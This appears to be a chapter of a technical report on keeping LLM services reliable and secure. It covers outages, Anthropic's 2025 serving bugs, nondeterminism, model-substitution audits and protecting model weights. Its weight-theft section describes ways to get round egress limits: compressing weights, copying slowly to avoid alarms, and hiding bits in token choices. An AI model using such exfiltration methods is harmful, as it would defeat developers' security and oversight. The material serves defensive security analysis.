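Providers explain only some of their outages, so it is hard to tell which kind of cause is more common today. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) covers about three hours on 16 February and gives no cause. Pingoru (2026), a site that tracks status pages, reproduces a short explanation in which Anthropic attributes errors on 26 and 27 March to poor network performance between parts of its serving system. ChatGPT had another disruption on 1 December, and OpenAI had given no cause when *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* (Schenck, 2026) reported it that afternoon.

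### Rolling out changes by cluster size

After the 2024 outage, OpenAI promised to introduce infrastructure changes in stages and to monitor both the services and the control plane at each stage. Because some faults grow with the size of the cluster, tests on small clusters cannot replace a test on a large one. A change should therefore go to a small cluster first, then a medium one, then a single large one.

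The wait between stages also has to be longer than the time caches can hide a failure. In December 2024 the whole installation took 29 minutes, and cached DNS records hid the problem for up to 20. A 40-minute wait after the first large cluster would probably have confined the outage to that cluster. But with eight such waits, a change takes more than five hours to reach every machine. That delay hardly matters for a monitoring program, but it is long for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using.

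### Serving without the control plane

Render moved its DNS servers to the data plane after its 2022 outage. When several of its control planes failed in May 2024, its customers' services kept running. OpenAI also planned to separate its control plane from its data plane and to test regularly whether the data plane could run on its own.

A cluster in this state can't replace failed machines or add copies of a model when demand rises, and its DNS answers gradually become outdated. Engineers have time to make repairs, but that time may be short for a model spread over many GPUs, since one broken GPU can stop the whole copy.

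### Emergency access

OpenAI also decided to build a way for engineers to reach the API servers however busy they are. Kubernetes can already give administrators' requests priority over those from programs, which helps as long as the servers still respond. The servers that lost their network in June 2025 needed something else, such as a management connection separate from the normal network. Both kinds of emergency access bypass some of the usual controls, so attackers would want them too. Operators have to store the credentials separately, record every use and practise with them, or they may not work when needed.

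### Spare capacity

If a provider divides its copies equally among n groups of clusters and wants to survive the loss of one group, it needs 1/(n − 1) more hardware than its traffic requires. For a service that needs 1,000 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, at $123,000 a year each, four groups require 333 spare copies, which cost about $41 million a year. Eleven groups require 100, which cost about $12 million. Smaller clusters also put much less load on each control plane, but engineers have more clusters to manage. Dividing the copies this way doesn't protect the service if the same faulty change reaches every group.

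Spare GPUs can run lower-priority work until they are needed. In Google's test, a simulated inference service doubled from 26,000 to 52,000 containers by displacing lower-priority training jobs. Nearly all its containers started within about 10 seconds, but a large model would take minutes longer to load unless its weights were already in place. The displaced training jobs stop and lose the work done since they last saved their progress.

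Providers can also keep some spare capacity inside a model. DeepSeek V3 consists partly of sub-networks called experts. Each token uses only a few of them, and operators often run duplicates of the busiest ones to spread the load. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei Cloud uses these duplicates when one of the chips running the model fails. The remaining chips continue without the failed one after 10.2 seconds, whereas a full restart on 80 chips took 83.1 seconds. If no duplicate exists, the system can load the lost experts onto another chip, which takes longer, or run without them and be slightly less accurate. The method works only when a single chip fails, so a provider that loses a whole cluster still needs spare copies of the model somewhere else.

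## Wrong outputs without error messages: Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

During an outage, everyone can see that the service has failed. In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models had a less obvious problem: the service was running normally, but the answers had got worse. At first, the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. By the end of the month they were so frequent that Anthropic began an investigation, and its engineers found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, gives these details:

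| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Not given | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

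Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The corrupted probabilities and the compiler fault affected only TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API, so one customer could get faulty outputs while another, using the same model on the same day, did not. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

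### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On 5 August, some short requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens. Anthropic didn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. One plausible reason is that methods for extending a model's context often change how it represents word positions, which can make it slightly worse at short texts.

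A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August sent many more requests to these servers, and the share of requests reaching them peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18 percent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many people. If each request has a 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.992<sup>50</sup>) of having at least one misrouted. About 30 percent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. But the load balancer tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

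Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. It reached all of the company's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock later.

### Unlikely words in the answer

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed them up then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

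These symptoms were easier to recognise than those of the other two faults, but Anthropic still took eight days to reverse the change. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test can detect Thai characters in an English answer, but not incorrect English words.

### Rounding and the missing token

After calculating the probabilities, an engine usually discards the least likely tokens before it picks one at random. Claude's engine keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It should always keep the most likely token, but on TPUs it sometimes discarded it.

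The problem goes back to December 2024. Each Claude model is split across tens of chips or more, so sorting its probabilities requires data from many of them. The models calculated these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Each chip's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time.

The bf16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers, so the chip has to round 257. That number lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the rule for ties picks 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

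(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In 32 bits, both orders give 258. Chips that add the same numbers in different orders or precisions can therefore get different results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one is computed as more likely.

A mismatch in precision can also remove the most probable token. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.7010 is rounded to 0.6992. Suppose one step computes the highest probability in 32 bits as 0.7010, and the next step keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least 0.7010. The most probable token is then dropped because its bf16 probability is 0.6992. This example is simplified, but Anthropic traced the missing token to a mismatch of this kind.

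Anthropic's engineers had noticed the problem at temperature 0 and added a workaround. Temperature controls randomness, and at 0 the engine should always pick the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the engine used an operation called approximate top-k, which may make small mistakes about the least likely candidates. A common method divides the vocabulary into groups, keeps the most probable token in each and sorts only those. When two likely tokens fall into the same group, the method drops the less likely one, but it always keeps the most probable token overall. Because of a compiler bug, the version used for Claude sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable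 token.

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 and then, after reports from users, for Opus 3. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

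### Why tests and monitoring missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a new version with benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers), safety tests, speed measurements and spot checks, then releases it to a small trial group.

Benchmarks are too imprecise to detect faults that affect few answers. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, and a request to the wrong server is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong, the overall score falls by only 0.08 points. The difference between two runs of n questions has a standard error of

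√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

Detecting a drop of 0.08 points at two standard errors takes about 2 million questions per run. If 16 percent of requests are affected, the score falls by 1.6 points and 5,000 questions are enough. Anthropic says Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a strange token in the middle of an answer may not affect the score. A benchmark that runs on a separate test server can't detect a routing error, because its questions never pass through the load balancer.

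Trial releases have the same weakness, since a small group produces few bad answers. The change that made the routing error much worse was an ordinary load balancer adjustment, and Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect it with the complaints that followed. Software that counts error codes can't detect bad answers either, because the servers reported success.

The best evidence was in users' conversations, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read these, particularly if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. Users have good reason to want such rules, but here the rules kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The three faults also overlapped and had different symptoms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

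### Similar complaints, different causes

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent Codex in October 2025. It added a feedback tool that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that ran it, and they were soon handling more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the version customers used, and engineers removed more than 60 optional settings to narrow down the possible causes.

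OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large cause. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI took out of service. In fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, a bug in how the engine restricted the choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Other problems were in the product. Codex replaces a conversation with a summary when it gets too long, and accuracy fell with each summary.

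Claude Code users complained again in spring 2026. This time Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, found nothing wrong with the inference layer or the API. The cause was three changes to the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
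- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was meant to do this once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its texts short, which made its code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users could not have told these problems from the serving bugs of 2025, because in both cases answers got worse for some people at some times and no error appeared. Product changes can be just as hard to find as serving bugs. The deletion bug passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. The instruction to be brief passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop.

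Careful records can help users prove that something has changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, with less research beforehand. This matched the symptoms well, but users can't tell from such records which layer is responsible.

A provider may also limit a model deliberately. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company's documentation for Claude Fable 5 then described a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness", without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised and would make the limits visible. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to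 an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

### Why identical requests get different answers

An engineer investigating a complaint will usually start by resending the same prompt. But a healthy engine may return a different answer even at temperature 0, and GRIEF had to allow for this.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured this with a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters. The company's researchers asked it 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

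Results vary because the batch size changes. Many programmers instead blame the GPU's parallel processors, which may finish in a different order each time, but when the researchers repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. With many requests in a batch, each processor can handle whole sums by itself. With few, some processors would be idle, so the GPU splits each sum among several of them and combines the parts. That changes the order of the additions, as in the example with 256. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no single user can see or control.

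Answers also vary with the number of GPUs that share a model, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* shows. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, the other texts in the batch can affect which experts process a token. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed random numbers produced answers that diverged at only a few token positions.

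These differences are mostly harmless, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. But they make real faults harder to find.

### Chips that miscalculate

A server chip with a small defect can return a wrong result without reporting any error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Such defects often show up only under certain conditions or after long use, so the chip may have passed its factory tests.

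Most of the evidence comes from training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that Meta attributed 6 unplanned interruptions, 1.4 percent of the total, to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that Google saw such events every week or two while training Gemini.

Meta's figures work out to one event per 144,000 days of GPU time. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 GPUs would have about five a week. This is only a rough guide to serving, which loads the chips differently, and Meta could count only errors that someone noticed.

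Engineers have a better chance of noticing a miscalculation during training, because a training run keeps measuring the model's error and a large miscalculation can make that measure jump. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced faults while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Recalculating the last step whenever they found a suspicious update effectively limited the damage. Smaller errors can escape such a check. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects that slightly disturb the weights without causing a failure.

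An inference engine has no such measure, because nobody knows what the correct answer to a user's question would have been. A defective chip also affects only the requests it handles. If one in 1,000 copies of the model is faulty, 0.1 percent of answers are at risk, an even smaller share than at the start of Anthropic's routing error.

### Checking which model answers

Customers also can't see which model produced an answer. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and a company could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Companies that resell access to closed models could do the same.

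*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a method that identifies models by their answers to specially chosen questions. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's API and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. The researchers treat a failed test as evidence, but not proof, that a service substituted another model, and the results don't cover the other 14 services.

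Unlike a gap of 47 points, subtler changes are hard to see. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider can blame a slightly low benchmark score on a higher temperature, and that customers can seldom afford to repeat the benchmark often enough to be sure. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests on models with less precise weights. None of the tests could reliably recognise the 8-bit versions of two of the three models.

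Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, which makes testing much easier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could use them to detect a single additional step of training, but only 23 percent of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It looks for prompts where the model is nearly tied between tokens, because even a tiny change to the model then visibly alters how often each one appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best of its kind.

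Providers can also mix in a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, tests for this. An auditor who has the weights of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is its probability. The score of an answer is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

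If the model's 100-token answers have an expected surprise of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, an answer of that length with a surprise of 85 scores 3.5.

Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores average out closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a provider that used another model for 10 percent of answers:

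| Advertised model | Model actually used | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Up to 400 tokens, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
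| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

One audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes of GPU time. It works well when the other model is clearly different, but it can completely miss the previous version of the same model. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 percent of audits. At that rate, an honest provider audited monthly has a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a single alarm is not enough to accuse anyone. The method also requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT.

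Many differences between providers come from carelessness. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, investigated reports of low scores and found that a large share came from wrong settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for companies that host its models. One uses long maths answers to expose cache bugs and losses from reduced precision, which short tests miss, and another checks whether the model calls outside tools correctly. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. An engineer who tested the older Kimi K2 on vLLM with Moonshot's checks recommends versions with corrected chat templates, the patterns that turn a conversation into a prompt (vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*).

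### Exact operations

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some related steps to 32-bit precision. The exact operation had become faster since the company chose the approximate one, so the change made the servers only slightly less efficient.

Extending this to the whole model would require far more memory and time. In 32 bits, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 280 GB instead of 140 GB, and reading them at every decoding step takes twice as long. Exact operations also protect only against faults in approximation and rounding, so they would not have prevented the routing error.

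### Making answers independent of the batch

Thinking Machines wrote GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. vLLM and SGLang now have similar modes, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* recommends vLLM's mode for several uses, including testing.

In deterministic mode, the GPU can't always use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines' test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of 34 percent. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second in this mode. An operator needs 32 to 56 percent more GPUs to make up for that. For 1,000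 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model at $123,000 a year each, this adds $39 million to $69 million a year.

The mode also slows down people who don't need it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, which normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them required repeatable answers, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual way and then recalculates them in fixed-size groups for that one request. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from there. LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, but the user who needs repeatable answers has to wait for each group to pass the check before seeing it.

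Even these modes don't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that a model gives every possible next token, bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B it did not:

| Engine | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Prefill instead of decode | Reused cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
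| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The numbers show how many of the comparisons gave identical results, and the last three rows all use the same attention software (Triton). Switching on such a mode therefore does not reliably rule out rounding as the cause of a wrong answer, even one that another user's request seems to trigger.

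Vosti, the researchers' own engine, has a computer-checked proof in two parts. The first shows that the engine's scheduling and caching never change what a request's calculation starts from, and the second shows that the GPU programs always do the same operations in the same order. The proof relies on the GPU compiler being correct, but the compiler fault at Anthropic shows that this is not certain. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or the normal mode of either vLLM or SGLang.

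Repeatable answers can still be wrong, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. A server with the corrupted probabilities might have produced the same Thai word every time. Repeatability would mainly have helped engineers find the faults, especially the compiler bug that depended on the batch size. It would also make defective chips easier to find, because any server that gave a different answer from identical machines would be suspect. For most providers, it makes sense to use a repeatable mode for tests and investigations and the faster mode for customers.

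### Testing the live service

Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such testing is much cheaper than making every answer repeatable. If each of 1,000 copies of a model handles 7,200 requests an hour, and the operator adds 100 test prompts of average length per copy each hour, the tests take up about 1.4 percent of capacity, which costs around $1.7 million a year.

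The tests should compare token probabilities with known good values, which reveals much smaller changes than marking answers right or wrong. Some test prompts have to pass through the load balancer, as customer requests do, or they will miss routing errors. Others have to go directly to each machine, or a single bad chip may go unnoticed for weeks. The tests also have to run at busy and quiet times, because some bugs depend on the batch size. Simple counters can also help. Anthropic could probably have found its routing error by counting the short requests that arrived at servers meant for long ones.

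Test prompts contain no private conversations, so engineers can examine every answer. But these prompts cover only situations someone thought of, so they can miss bugs like the deletion bug in Claude Code, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic therefore still asks users to report bad answers. A report is most useful when it includes the conversation and a record of which machine ran it, as in OpenAI's feedback tool, and users can decide whether to share this information.

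## Protecting the weights from theft

A developer may spend years training a model, and most of the result is in one set of files, the weights. Anyone with those files and enough GPUs can run the model, and the developer can't disable a stolen copy the way it can reset a stolen password. Quality tests that check whether an operator's servers are running the right model can't show whether someone else is running it too. Theft matters for closed models such as Claude and GPT, because anyone can already download the weights of an open one.

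### Why a database is easier to protect

A hospital also keeps valuable data on servers that people reach over the internet, but its database can release one record at a time. A program that shows a patient's next appointment requests only that patient's record. The database checks whether the program is allowed to read it and logs the request. A program that suddenly requests 100,000 records stands out.

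An inference engine has to keep the whole model ready in GPU memory, because even models that use only some of their weights for each token need different ones for the next. On ordinary servers, the weights in memory are decrypted. Encrypting the files in storage helps if someone steals a disk, but every server needs the key each time it starts. A service that runs 1,000 copies of a model on ordinary servers therefore has 1,000 decrypted sets of weights on machines that process text from strangers. An attacker who takes over one of those machines, for example through an internal port without a login, may be able to read the entire model.

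A thief also gets the model without the safeguards around it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog rud.is, gives an example. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the public model, Fable 5, runs with more filters that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could therefore run Mythos 5 without an invitation.

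One advantage for the defender is that a tenth of a model's weights is close to useless, unlike a tenth of a hospital's database, which still exposes a tenth of its patients. A developer that notices the theft before it is complete has therefore lost little.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The scale ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker it can probably stop:

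| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

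*SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since turned the scale's top level into requirements for AI data centres. It describes the attackers at that level as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for protecting research ideas that improve models. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can give one away.

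Anthropic uses a different scale, its AI Safety Levels, and protects its strongest models at the third level, ASL-3. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that these protections should stop most non-state attackers, such as criminals, activists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. The protections are closest to SL3 but fall short of that level against insiders.

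By August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it still could not stop the most capable state attackers and said that no other leading developer could either, according to rud.is. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, so its statement is stronger evidence about itself than about the rest of the industry. But the statement fits RAND's view of the top security level. Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that such protection is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies when it explained a new version of its safety policy.

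According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's new policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. It does not bind Anthropic to reach that level alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains the company's reasoning that if a developer took such measures and its competitors did not, it might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. The argument also serves Anthropic's interests, because the company would otherwise have had to slow down.

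### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as part of a programme of more than 100 new security controls. Many were standard practice at other security-conscious companies. One control, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes as more unusual and experimental, limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. Security systems can block unusually large flows.

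The limit works because weights are so big. The time a thief needs to copy them is

time = number of weights × bits per weight / bits per second

A model with one trillion weights at one byte (8 bits) each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares it with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at two bytes per weight:

| Rate at which data can leave | Llama, 140 GB | Trillion-weight model, 1 TB |
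|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 3 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 93 days |

A security team is unlikely to investigate an alarm and stop a theft within 13 minutes, but it has many chances to do so over nine days, even if it misses the first signs.

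A low limit on outgoing bandwidth is practical because a model's answers are small. If one copy of a model produces 2,000 tokens per second across all its users, at about 4 bytes of text per token, it sends 64 kilobits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second is more than 150 times that. Such a limit would do less to protect a customer database, because a stolen record looks much like one that a user requested.

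A limit on outgoing data protects a large service less well than a small one. If each server has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls 100 servers can take a different part of a 1 TB model from each and finish in a little over two hours. The limit therefore has to cover all the servers together. But 1,000 copies of the model produce 64 megabits of genuine text per second, so the shared limit must be at least that high, and at that rate the model could be stolen in 35 hours. To slow theft further, the operator has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

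Limits on outgoing data also have to allow for other legitimate traffic. Servers send out logs and measurements, researchers move data, and the entire file of a new model has to be sent to every data centre that will run it. Each of these may need an exception, and a thief could look for one to exploit. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls among its next steps. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out which data was leaving its systems, and that this helped it detect and respond to attacks.

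Outsiders can't easily judge how well the limits work. In 2025 Anthropic called them preliminary and hoped eventually to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. The February 2026 report claims only that they make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The August version lists the limits among ten notable controls, but rud.is points out that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without revealing which.

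### Ways around the limit

A thief can shrink the file before copying it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8. At 10 megabits per second, this cuts the copying time from nine days to less than five. The model gets slightly worse, but the thief may not mind. However, the compression uses computing power inside the victim's network, which gives the victim another chance to detect the theft.

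A thief could copy the weights slowly to avoid setting off an alarm. At 5 percent of a 10-megabit-per-second allowance, copying 1 TB takes about six months. The developer may have released a better model by then, but the old one could still be dangerous or commercially useful.

An attacker could also smuggle the weights out inside ordinary answers. An attacker who controls an engine can influence which of several suitable words it picks, and use each choice to send a little information to an accomplice posing as a customer. If every token carries one hidden bit, one copy of the model producing 2,000 tokens per second would need 127 years to send 1 TB, while a thousand copies sharing the work would need 46 days. This attack requires control of much of the service, but limiting the volume of output can't stop it because the hidden data adds no text.

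Checking a model's answers might reveal whether someone is using them to smuggle out its weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* found that an inference engine that hasn't been tampered with produces nearly the same tokens when rerun with the same random numbers. A second, trusted machine can therefore recompute a sample of answers and look for unexpected tokens. By October 2026, Anthropic had a related prototype running on live traffic. It checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, mainly in case an attacker secretly alters a model. By then it had caught one harmless glitch.

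Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data centre. Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals in October 2026 because it is building more of its own.

### Two-person approval and insiders

An employee at Anthropic who wants access to the weights has to confirm the request with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so a thief who has stolen one employee's password and laptop still needs to deceive someone else. The permission is also temporary. Stolen credentials are less useful because employees with special rights in the cloud have to log in again every hour and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks.

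Requiring approval protects the weights when a person requests them, but servers load most copies automatically. When a server fails at night, its replacement has to fetch the weights immediately, or users will have to wait until an employee is available to approve the request. An attacker who controls such a server, or can change the code it runs, can bypass approval. This is why Anthropic also requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security software.

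A second person's approval can become a formality, because someone who approves 50 requests a day will probably not read each one carefully. The better remedy is to make requests rare. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed research tools that let employees work with a model without direct access to its weights. The plans also included decoys such as fake weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these, so an alarm from one is rarely false.

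None of this reliably stops a trusted employee who works with an accomplice or knows the gaps in the system. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the revision minor, but it affects the people best placed to steal a model. The policy's definition covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Read literally, that could include technicians at the cloud companies that host Claude, even if they have no permission to see the weights. Anthropic requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders.

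### Fewer copies

Every additional place that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. A developer can reduce the number of places by deleting old versions, keeping the master copy in one store and blocking anyone from saving weights elsewhere. Anthropic enforces that block with its cloud providers' tools.

The number of copies that serve users is harder to reduce, because demand determines it. A developer can put them in fewer data centres, but it then needs more spare capacity in case one fails. Selling a model through other companies' platforms, as Anthropic does, adds places to guard, and a thief only has to break into the least secure one.

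### Separated networks

The strictest option is an air gap, where the machines holding the weights have no connection to outside networks. This can work for storing a model or for some research, but not for serving the public, because prompts have to come in and answers have to go out. The closest alternative is an isolated network with a single connection that accepts only text in a fixed format and limits how much can pass.

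Isolation makes everyday work slower. Engineers can't simply download a library or look at a faulty server from home, and every security update has to pass through the same restricted entry point. Anthropic has changed its view of whether isolation is worthwhile. In 2025 it wrote that air-gapped networks might eventually be necessary. *Previous goals*, an archive of its plans, records that by May 2026 early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

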